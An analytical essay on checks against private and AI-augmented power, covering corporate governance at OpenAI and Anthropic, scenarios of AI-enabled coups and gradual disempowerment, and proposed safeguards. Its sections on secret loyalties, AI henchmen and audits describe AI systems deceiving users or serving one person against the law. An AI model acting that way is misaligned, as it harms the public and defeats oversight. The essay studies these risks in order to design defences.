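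In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls a government private if it can give orders to and punish people who have no say in how it rules. Many American workplaces fit this description. Her examples include poultry workers who could not leave the line to use a toilet, and shop workers who waited unpaid while managers searched their bags. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for political views expressed at home. Anderson mainly wants workers to have a voice, as in Germany, where employees of companies with more than 2,000 staff elect half of the supervisory board. She doesn't propose applying the Bill of Rights to every workplace.

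### Whether people can leave

The usual reply is that workers can resign, whereas Gibbon's Romans had almost nowhere to go. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a commentary printed with Anderson's book, added that firms compete for workers and that many treat staff well as a result. Anderson answered that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

Being able to leave a job protects a worker only from treatment bad enough to outweigh what she would lose by leaving. As a rough illustration, if her job is worth 100 to her, her next best job is worth 90, and she would lose another 5 by changing jobs, her employer can treat her worse by up to 15 before she gains by leaving. If she lives in a company town and would also lose her home and her neighbours, the loss from changing jobs might be 50 instead of 5, and the employer could impose up to 60. If every employer nearby searches bags,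 she can't avoid the searches by changing jobs.

Contracts can make it harder for workers to leave an employer. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that about 30 million American workers had signed agreements not to join a competitor. It banned most such agreements in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the ban, and the agency dropped its appeal the next year.

Being able to leave a firm protects only the people who deal with it. Anthropic, an AI company, makes this point about its own industry in its 2023 statement *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public can't charge it for the harm it does to them. Competition may make this problem worse, because a firm that pays to protect strangers can lose customers to one that doesn't.

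### When distrust of private power enlarges the state

The strongest objection to extending constitutional distrust to private power is that somebody, usually the state, has to enforce the new limits. A government that could punish unfair hosts and biased newspapers would have more power than most of the people it restrained. The break-even formula for worst-case design can help identify which limits are worthwhile. A limit with a downside of 10 that halves a harm of 20 is worthwhile only if more than half of those it restrains are bad. If the harm is 1,000, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. The case for strict limits is therefore strong for a company that governs a province but weak for dinner parties.

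Private power can also restrain the state. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) describes how the United States Department of Defense demanded use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the company sued. A firm without power could hardly have refused. But Abiri objects that such questions should not depend on the moral courage of one chief executive, and that only public institutions can settle them. He seems right that public institutions should have this authority, though a legislature controlled by the president's party may not use it.

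### Competition law, directors' duties and regulators

Since constitutions leave most private power unchecked, other institutions have to restrain it. Competition law keeps markets open so that customers and workers can go elsewhere. American law allows a company to be a monopoly unless it gains or keeps that position by improper means, and enforcement is slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020 and won in 2024, but in 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Breaking up a dangerous firm can also fail to remove the danger, because the resulting firms may be dangerous too.

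Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care, to the company and its shareholders. These duties can stop a chief executive from robbing investors but do very little for anyone else. A public benefit corporation, a form that both OpenAI and Anthropic now use, must also consider the public. Anthropic concedes that this form alone doesn't make directors answer to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

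Regulators can act on behalf of people outside a firm and inspect it before it does harm. But they need the information and independence that Parliament lacked in 1773, and a powerful firm can influence the legislators who set regulators' budgets. The remaining check is the board of directors, which sits inside the company and can usually dismiss its chief executive.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

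OpenAI gave its board more independence than most companies do. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*, OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money, kept the nonprofit in charge and capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The directors had no duty to increase profits. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, helped design the arrangement.

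On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors clearly had the legal power to dismiss him. But more than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom owned valuable stakes in OpenAI, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

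In Madison's terms, OpenAI's directors had the constitutional means and a motive to act, but they could not run the company without its staff, who defeated the main check on the chief executive by refusing to accept the directors' order. A year later in Seoul, soldiers' reluctance to follow orders helped to uphold a constitutional limit. People who can refuse to cooperate may protect a ruler as well as restrain one, especially if they share in his success.

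The directors also made resistance easier by giving only a vague reason. They never described a breach that employees could recognize for themselves, as South Koreans could recognize an attempt to stop the Assembly from voting. If the board had published clear evidence, it might have kept enough support to survive.

None of this proves that the board was right. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The employees may have stopped a bad decision. But Microsoft had great influence over the outcome through its money and job offers despite having no seat on the board, so denying investors a vote does not make a company independent of them.

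### How OpenAI and Anthropic are governed now

Both companies have since changed their structures, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The table shows who holds the main powers over each company.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove all of them | An independent trust can appoint and remove four of seven, and the founders control the vote on the other three |
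| Do the overseers have a financial interest? | The foundation owns about 26 per cent of the company | The trustees are meant to have none |
| Who can stop the release of a model? | The chief executive decides, but the foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The prospectus does not make this clear |

OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. On paper, its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But Stokel-Walker reports that many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Montesquieu had the same complaint about Venice's separate councils. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

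The foundation also has a great deal to lose, since its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Its directors can't pocket this money, but they might hesitate to halt a profitable model because the foundation's future grants depend on the company's value.

Anthropic's trust avoids that conflict. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could choose only one of five directors in 2023, and its share was due to grow to a majority. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust still can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so. This extra step makes a hasty dismissal less likely, but it also gives a chief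 executive time to organize his supporters.

The trust relies heavily on who is selected as a trustee. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who were then to elect their own successors. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Stokel-Walker, however, describes changes to the present structure as very difficult, because several parties have to agree.

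Anthropic's seven founders share a special vote worth 50.1 per cent on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use it. Requiring a majority of seven is safer than trusting one person, but how much safer depends on the founders' independence, and they include Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

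Outside investors have few votes but may have influence in other ways. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, together hold about two thirds of Anthropic's non-voting stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If the trustees confronted the founders, these companies could take sides, much as Microsoft did in 2023.

Employees could put similar pressure on OpenAI's safety committee if it halted a model they wanted to release. But the committee, unlike the board of 2023, has its power set out in an agreement with California's attorney general, an elected official who would have grounds to intervene if the company ignored it.

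## Whether AI-augmented individuals could escape constitutional constraints

OpenAI's employees could defeat its board in 2023 because the company could not run without them. If AI systems had been doing their work, the outcome would have depended on whether the directors or Altman controlled those systems. An AI-augmented individual is a person who can do, by directing AI systems, what used to take the willing work of many people. Nobody can yet replace an army or a civil service in this way. If somebody could, the limits that rely on other people's labour would probably weaken before those that rely on fixed dates or a rival's strength.

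### An official, a company head and an enhanced mind

A president who replaced soldiers and tax inspectors with AI systems would face the same constitutional limits. Courts could annul her orders, the legislature could impeach her, and her term would end on the same day. But she would need fewer people's cooperation to ignore these limits.

A company head augmented by AI holds no public office, so under the state action doctrine most American constitutional rights would not bind him. Criminal law, regulators and his own board could still restrain him, as long as the state remained stronger than he was.

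The third case is a person with an enhanced mind, perhaps because her parents selected her genes before birth. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on human intelligence amplification, gives a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points as an example of strong enhancement. Like La Boétie's tyrant, such a person would still have only one body, so she would need other people as much as any politician does, though she might be better at persuading them.

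| Limit | Official who uses AI | Company head who uses AI | Person with an enhanced mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on cooperation | Weakens as AI replaces soldiers and officials | Weakens as AI replaces employees | Holds |
| Leaks and refusals | Weaken as fewer people take part | Weaken as fewer people take part | Hold, unless nobody can follow what she is doing |
| Vetoes | Apply, if whoever carries out the act waits for consent | Only a board or regulator may have one | Apply only if she holds office |
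| Term limits | Apply | None | Apply only if she holds office |
| Courts | Can annul her orders | Can fine or jail him while the state is stronger | Can treat her like anyone else |
| Competition | Comes from other parties and states | Comes from other firms | Comes from other able people, and from AI |

### What the limits assume about people

Many restraints on rulers don't appear in any constitution. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls them "implicit guardrails" and lists about thirty, most of which exist because people carry out the work of government.

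A ruler's dependence on cooperation restrains him even when nobody refuses an order, because it limits whom he can hire. Tyrants choose henchmen for their loyalty, and the ablest people often won't serve them, so tyrannies tend to be badly run. An AI system could be both obedient and capable. Rulers also need productive subjects. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly a quarter of Cambodia's population, which crippled the country's ability to fight, and then fell to a Vietnamese invasion. If machines did the farming and the fighting, a ruler who cared nothing for his subjects would have one less reason to keep them alive.

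A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose a crime needs 100 people and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one of them talks is about 87 per cent. With five people, it is about 10 per cent. AI systems that report only to their users would let those users do the work of the other 95 people without adding anyone who might talk.

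Refusals are useful partly because people differ. One officer in a hundred may refuse an order that the rest would obey, and the others may hear about it. A hundred copies of the same AI system would probably all refuse or all obey. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and reported it as one. Fisher cites his case but wrongly describes it as a refusal to launch nuclear weapons. It is better evidence for independent judgement than for disobedience, and an AI system might sometimes exercise such judgement too.

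A veto works only if whoever carries out an act waits for consent. A company's board can forbid a use of AI, but if the system obeys its user and doesn't report to the board, the directors may never learn that the user went ahead. Speed adds to the problem because a committee that can examine ten decisions a month can't examine ten thousand.

Courts are slow too. Almost nine months passed between the first and last rulings against Trump's emergency tariffs. In that time, an executive that could write and apply a new order every day could have issued more than 250, although judges could answer with one ruling broad enough to cover them all. The state's shortage of staff also protects people. Almost everyone breaks some law, as Fisher notes, and the police overlook most of it. A ruler whose AI systems detected every breach could pick almost any opponent to prosecute.

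Term limits depend less on other people's work. Fisher warns that if AI made society move ten times faster, one presidential term would be like 40 years in power, but this is true only if everything speeds up. If half of a president's work went ten times faster and the other half didn't change, she would get through about 1.8 times as much, making a four-year term worth about seven years. If nine tenths of it sped up, the term would be worth about 21 years. Some things that matter to a constitution wouldn't speed up at all, such as how often fixed-term judgeships fall vacant. A term limit could therefore still work fairly well under automation, if somebody could still make the president leave.

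Competition between firms depends partly on people changing jobs, as when experts leave a large company and use what they know to found a rival. AI workers can't resign, so a fully automated firm might keep its discoveries to itself. It might also grow larger than firms can now, because it would have no employees putting their own interests ahead of the firm's.

### Loyal systems, secret loyalties and exclusive access

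Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the most serious possibility, that one person or a small group could seize control of a state. It names three developments that would make this easier, all of which require AI far more capable than any that existed at the time.

The first is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Forethought does not expect this by default, because many people will want government systems to obey the law. But leaders have real authority, and it is hard to specify what a system should do when it is unclear whether an order is lawful. A government would have little use for a system that refused every doubtful order, but a system that always gave the leader the benefit of the doubt would do little to constrain them. In a war or an emergency, a state might adopt such systems before anyone had settled how they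 should handle doubtful orders.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its declared purpose. Developers can already train systems to deceive their users, but in 2025 this deception was basic and easy to discover. Adding such deception to a prominent system also took a lot of technical work, which would have been hard to hide from colleagues. It would be easier to hide if AI systems did most of the work of building new ones. Detection methods should also improve, so it is uncertain whether inspectors would fall behind.

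Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI much more capable than everyone else's. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. If AI made research much faster, a lead of a few months could become a very large advantage. Forethought also expects rising costs to reduce the number of organisations that can build leading systems.

The argument rests on scenarios and on a forecast that AI will surpass human experts at most of what governments and armies do. It includes no estimate of how likely anyone is to attempt a seizure of power or to succeed. On this argument, constitutional designers should worry mainly about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, who already have authority over the institutions that would adopt the systems. A private person who subscribes to an AI model lacks that authority, however productive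 the model makes her.

### Losing power without a coup

Hadshar also thinks that power could become concentrated gradually, without anyone overthrowing a government. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, she described how citizens might lose their economic leverage, which they have because they can withhold their labour and because governments need to tax their earnings. If AI did all the valuable work, a government could fund itself from the AI industry, much as some autocracies do from oil, and would have less reason to care what citizens wanted.

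Rich people could also turn money into labour more easily. A billionaire today has to find people who have the right skills and are willing to do what he wants, and very large organisations become hard to run. With enough computing power, he could add AI workers almost immediately and spend what he earns from their work on more of them.

Citizens might understand less of what was happening if events moved too fast for anyone to follow without AI. Whoever controlled the systems that summarised the news could then influence what voters, journalists and judges noticed. Powerful people could also use AI to hide the truth.

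Qureshi objected that people who had fought for the vote were unlikely to give it up. Hadshar agreed and said she expected elections in countries like the United States to continue. In the scenario she described, parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts to people without jobs wins, while a small group of very rich people decides foreign policy and investment. Augustus similarly kept the Roman senate after taking its power.

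This scenario needs several things to go wrong at once. Unemployed voters would still be a majority, and a candidate who promised to tax and break up AI companies should do well with them. Hadshar answers that people may not notice the change in time, may be busy with a war or another crisis, or may be content because they are getting richer. She also said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its present level.

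### How much work one person can direct

Programming provides the best evidence so far of how much one person can do with AI. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that AI agents supervised by one engineer translated 535,496 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. The code was for Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which owns the company behind Bun, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the job. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's coding program, which suggests that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices.

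Nobody could have read all that code in the time available, since at 500 lines an hour it would take one person about 27 working weeks. The engineer could still supervise the work because the agents were copying an existing program, whose behaviour could be compared with the new version's. A president who automated a welfare office would have no such standard for judging whether it treated people fairly.

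Gains in ordinary work seem to be smaller. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that wanted its developers to double their output. They nearly did, submitting about 1.8 times as many proposed changes to its programs. Another developer normally reviews each change before it takes effect, much as a second chamber reviews a bill. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 changes submitted at the start, about 11 had not been reviewed by a person. Later, developers submitted about 180 changes in the same time, and about 58 had not been reviewed by a person.

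The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, so the company may have been right to relax its checks. But it removed human approval simply because it was slow, and nobody had to seize power for this to happen. A government under pressure to work faster could also remove human approval from decisions that are much harder to undo than a faulty line of code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 changes per quarter. Among people who ran fleets of AI agents, the share of changes that someone else reviewed fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. For changes without signs of AI use, it stayed near 80 per cent. Some of this difference must have another cause, since the changes made by people who ran fleets were already reviewed less often before they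 had the agents.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday measures how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have a more independent system, which Fortune (2026) says could set its own research questions.

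One person can therefore direct far more work than before when the task is clear and the result is easy to check. None of this evidence comes from policing, tax collection or war. A ruler who had to correct half of her officials' longer tasks herself would still need human help.

### Chips, rivals and systems that refuse

Someone who no longer needs employees still needs chips, electricity and people to maintain the machines. Governments can find and regulate large data centres because their power use and heat make them hard to hide. A user can also depend on others for access to a model. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the AI model Sumner used for the Bun project became unavailable soon afterwards because the United States had imposed export controls.

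This dependence constrains a company head more than a president, who may be in charge of the agency that imposes the controls. The constraint would weaken if robots could do the physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots would have to improve a great deal before they could build and repair everything an AI system needs, so for now a strike by technicians could stop the system.

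Rivals with similar AI might provide a more lasting check. If a president used AI to search for loopholes in the constitution, the opposition could use its own AI to find those loopholes first. Forethought accepts that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities, but it is concerned that access will be unequal. A rival whose AI is six months behind may be able to expose what the leader is doing but not stop it.

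AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do, because they have no family to threaten and no career to lose. A soldier may give in if he expects his comrades to obey, but copies of a system that won't fire on civilians would all refuse together. However, whoever trains the system may be able to retrain it. A president can't easily change what soldiers think is right, but she might order a new version of the army's software. Refusal by AI therefore protects people only if the person it restrains can't retrain the system alone.

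### Whether enhanced people would be less dangerous

Enhanced humans would probably concentrate power less than AI systems would, partly because nobody can copy an enhanced person a million times. Someone enhanced before birth would need about twenty years to grow up, and the technology may become cheaper and spread in that time. Enhanced people will also die, whereas Fisher warns that an AI system faithful to one person's wishes might enforce them forever.

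*HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that societies usually rely on a moral majority to restrain people who break its rules. Widely available enhancement makes this majority more capable along with everyone else. But if only a few people have it, they may escape the majority's control or start breaking its rules.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists possible objections, many of which its author does not hold. Ordinary people might find it harder to understand what enhanced people were doing, notice their lies and punish them. An early group of enhanced people might form a close community whose members shared the same mistakes and seldom corrected one another. Parents who ignored warnings about the technology might raise children with a similar disregard for rules.

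The essay assumes open access, but the first users of an expensive technology are usually rich. An early group could therefore stay ahead for a long time even if the price later fell. They would still need voters, soldiers or employees, and those people could refuse. A designer should therefore worry more about an average senator who commands an army of machines than about a brilliant one who still depends on people.

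### Whether secure power would make rulers better

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd argues that "secure power probably purifies", nearly the opposite of Acton's view that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Past rulers feared rivals who might kill them and their families, needed their subjects' labour and listened to advisers who lied to them. A ruler with a loyal artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, would have none of these problems. Since most people feel more goodwill than malice, and such a ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing, Herd expects the ruler to treat people well and improve over time.

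Herd estimates a 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good or very good result if one person held such power, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a truly horrible one. He says that he is very uncertain and that it would be safer not to build such AI until people understand it better. He argues that one person holding this power is the lesser evil because he fears that if many people had AI capable of inventing weapons, a single vicious person could do enormous harm, and that only constant surveillance could prevent it.

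He is right that fear, greed and ignorance explain much of the harm that rulers do. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber. A president who expects to go to prison has more reason to cling to office. A truthful adviser might have prevented what happened in the Soviet region of Ryazan, where a party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production later collapsed.

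Herd's main historical example is weaker. He argues that Russian nobles mistreated their serfs for profit and seldom out of sadism, but says he learned everything he knows about the period by asking AI models. One critic replied that someone willing to hurt others for a small profit is dangerous even if he takes no pleasure in it. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to a ruler who could have anything. That would remove one motive for cruelty, but people also hurt others for status, revenge or a cause.

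Older writers expected security to corrupt rulers rather than purify them. In Machiavelli's account, Roman nobles behaved worse once they had nothing left to fear, as did the sheltered heirs in Polybius's cycle of governments. These stories are partly legend, and Herd could reply that the nobles still had rivals and could still gain from exploiting the poor. Nobody has ever held power as secure as he imagines, so we can't tell from history which effect it would have.

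Acton's presumption still applies despite this uncertainty because, besides claiming that power corrupts, he held that suspicion should increase with power when no court can try the person who holds it. A ruler with complete security would be the extreme case, since his subjects could not test whether he had improved and could do nothing if he hadn't.

Herd's own figures also support limits on such a ruler. If the chance of a horrible ruler is 10 per cent, the break-even formula for worst-case design favours a limit that halves the harm he does when that harm is more than 18 times the loss the limit causes under a good ruler. If the chance is 1 per cent, the harm must be more than 198 times the loss. The harm from a permanent tyranny over everyone could easily exceed both thresholds. This doesn't answer Herd's fear of giving dangerous AI to everybody, but it is a strong reason to limit whoever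 controls it.

The ruler would also have to win power before it could purify him, and Herd concedes that the competition favours bad people and makes them worse. Even a good winner might make a terrible moral mistake and never correct it, for instance by denying that AI systems can suffer if they can. Herd hopes that an honest AI adviser would point out the mistake, but the ruler could tell it to soften its criticism, and nobody else could make him listen.

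## Institutional equivalents for AI-augmented power

Herd's imagined ruler could order his honest AI adviser to soften its criticism, so the adviser would restrain him only for as long as he liked. Any substitute for the soldiers and officials who could once refuse an order should pass three tests:

1. Motive: do the people or systems doing the checking have a reason of their own to do it?
2. Means: can they stop, expose or punish an abuse without help from the person they are checking?
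3. Independence: does the check keep working if that person wants to switch it off?

Madison wanted each branch of government to have the motive and the means to resist the others. A check on AI-augmented power should also be tested separately for independence, because whoever controls the training of AI systems might remove their refusals with one order. A president who dislikes a stubborn general, by contrast, has to dismiss him, find a replacement and hope that the other officers accept the change.

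### Refusal by the AI itself

The most direct substitute for people who refuse is an AI system that refuses. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a document about the values and behaviour it wants them to have. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) hope that Claude will see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and will refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

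Claude's refusal to help people seize power is absolute only for the most severe and flagrant attempts. In other cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Winning an election is legitimate by these criteria, but postponing one indefinitely or ignoring a court ruling is not. If Claude becomes persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

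The absolute rules limit Claude's own actions and do not direct it to stop other people's coups. This seems wise, because a system that sabotaged governments whenever it suspected a plot would itself be a dangerous power. Askell and colleagues also point out that Claude often sees only part of a situation, and that people may deceive it to provoke a harmful intervention.

Training can supply something that works like a motive, and refusal is an effective means if the ruler has no other system to turn to. The weak point is independence, because Anthropic writes the document, expects to revise it and trains the models. The document also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that it is right. This is reasonable because developers may give a model bad values by mistake, and a model that resisted correction would keep them. But it means that people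 outside Anthropic can rely on Claude's refusals only as far as they can rely on whoever controls its training.

The document also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it, as Abiri notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, but the models that do military work may have been trained differently.

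### AI that follows the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing an AI's refusals on public law instead of a company's values. It focuses on future AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do on a computer. The paper argues that these agents should serve the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them, especially in government.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only to keep their boss out of trouble. A henchman would help with any crime that was unlikely enough to be discovered. Human officials have more to fear because they can go to prison themselves. In one example, a prisoner will permanently lose some of his sight unless he gets medicine every day for a month. A guard who withheld it out of spite would risk prosecution or a lawsuit. A henchman running the prison pharmacy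 would consider only whether anyone was likely to blame the warden.

Legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into computer code, which would be hopeless for a rule like "deliberate indifference to serious medical needs". O'Keefe and colleagues reply that leading AI systems can already read and reason about statutes and court decisions with some reliability. They also want evidence that AI agents obey the law before the agents get powerful jobs, just as the FBI generally won't hire convicted felons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to the law of agency, under which a person who breaks the law for an employer is still responsible for it. That rule helps stop employers from profiting from harm to others.

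Public law has an important advantage over a company's document because legislators make it and courts interpret it. But a law-following AI is then only as good a check as the legislature and the courts, and, like popular resistance, it works best when the rule is clear. In Zimbabwe, such a system would probably have accepted the law that extended Mnangagwa's term, unless it had decided for itself that the change needed a referendum. In South Korea, it might have done better, because there was plainly no war or comparable emergency when Yoon declared martial law.

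*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A police officer who notes who spoke at one public meeting does little damage, but an AI system that did this at every meeting in the country would give a ruler a list of the opposition. Askell and colleagues try to fill such gaps by asking Claude to consider what checks and balances are for, even where the law does not require them. This relies again on the company's judgement, which law-following AI was supposed to replace.

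The idea is still at an early stage. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it only as "plausibly desirable".

### A company's document and a model's character

Abiri's main objection to Anthropic's document is that publishing it does not make the company answerable to the people it affects. People use Claude in dozens of countries, but a team in San Francisco chose its values. In 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for an AI model. Their principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social measures than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning. Abiri complains that the 2026 document does not mention this experiment.

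The experiment shows that the public can help write such a document, but not that the company would find a public document harder to stop using, since it would still train the model. And 1,000 Americans have no more authority over users in other countries than Anthropic does. Public drafting would mainly help if a law then required the company to use the result.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, made a broader objection in *All Watched Over* (July 2026). He argued that developers should train good behaviour into AI, but that a model's personality is "never a substitute for our democratic process". He observed that the United States has not had 250 years of saintly presidents and has relied instead on checks and balances. He concluded that no single party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence.

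Barak works for OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, but his argument applies to OpenAI's models too. Training an AI to be good revives Plato's hope of educating good guardians. The hope is more reasonable for AI than it was for emperors, because developers can test a model far more thoroughly than Seneca could test Nero, and they can correct it afterwards. But relying on training alone leaves the public with no other protection if the developers judge wrongly.

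### Joint approval and audits

Requiring several people to approve a change in training would address the main weakness of refusal by AI, because a president who could not retrain the army's systems alone could not remove their refusals alone. A state could require the same approval for other very dangerous uses, such as letting AI control weapons. Requiring three of five approvers to agree guards against both abuse and needless obstruction, but only if they decide independently, so they should come from different institutions and parties.

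The AI system itself has to wait for the approvers' consent, because a rule that merely requires the president to ask is a parchment barrier she could ignore. She must also be unable to replace the approvers. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, she could probably replace those in an American executive agency, and placing them outside the executive branch might raise other constitutional problems. Some military uses can't wait for a vote. For example, the approvers could authorize a missile defence system in advance for defined attacks and review afterwards how the army had used it.

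Approvers also need to know whether an AI system has a secret loyalty, because such a system would seem trustworthy until it had occasion to act on that loyalty. Auditors therefore need to search for hidden loyalties before the state relies on the system. They can test how it behaves, examine how its developers trained it and find out who could have altered it.

Suppose that one system in 100 has a secret loyalty, and that an audit detects it 60 per cent of the time but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound systems. Only about 11 per cent of its alarms would be real, so an alarm should be treated as a reason to investigate, not as proof. If three such audits used independent methods, about 94 per cent of disloyal systems would be flagged at least once, but so would about 14 per cent of sound ones. If all three used the same method, they would tend to miss the same loyalties.

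Auditors' motives depend on who hires them. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. A legislature could instead assign auditors and guarantee them access by law. The power to shut things down would make auditors dangerous too, and they wouldn't need it as long as they could publish their findings and the approvers could act on them.

### Several suppliers for the state

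A state that buys all of its AI from one company depends on that company's honesty. Suppose each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of having built a secret loyalty into its systems. With one supplier, there is a 2 per cent chance that every system the state uses is disloyal. If five independent suppliers each provide a fifth of the systems, the chance that most systems are disloyal falls to less than 0.01 per cent.

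But the chance that at least one of the five suppliers is disloyal rises to almost 10 per cent, so it matters how the state divides the work. If one supplier runs the army's systems, another runs the police's and a third counts the votes, a single disloyal supplier could be enough for a coup, and adding suppliers would have made the state less safe. The state should therefore use several suppliers within each vital service, so that no company's systems could seize control without the others noticing. The suppliers must also be separate, because five that build on the same underlying model offer no more protection than one.

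Suppliers have a commercial motive to expose a competitor's disloyal system. They don't have much motive to expose the president who buys from them.

### AI as a fourth power

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a new division of power that treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. It argues that such systems already screen job applicants, approve loans and decide what news people see, which human institutions used to do. It doesn't claim that AI is conscious or should be a legal person.

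As in a mixed constitution, each of the four should be able to check the others. People can refuse to use an AI system, the state can ban it, and the company that owns it can limit what it does. As AI's checks on the other three, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list price manipulation, misinformation and moving too fast for regulators. These are ways AI can cause harm, so a designer would hardly want to preserve them as checks.

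AI also fails the test of independence, at least for now. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede that its authority comes entirely from the people and institutions that use it. If a company owns an AI system and can retrain it, counting the two as separate powers repeats the mistake that Montesquieu saw in Venice, where separate councils drew their members from the same nobility. A better approach is to ask who controls each system and to give the people who must check those controllers AI systems of their own.

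Two of the more specific proposals in *The Digital Gorilla* would help with this: public AI infrastructure and authority that expires.

### AI for legislatures and courts

Public AI infrastructure would give the state and the public AI that does not depend on private companies. If only the executive has it, the gap between the executive and the bodies that check it will grow. A legislature with its own AI could examine thousands of decisions made by automated agencies, which a committee of people could never do in time.

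Courts need it for a different reason. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled during the pandemic. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and a public outcry forced the government to abandon it. The students could compare their grades because they all got them at the same time. But if an automated welfare office wrongly refuses people one at a time over several years, they may never learn of one another. A court that could search all the decisions for a pattern might find a fault that no single victim could prove.

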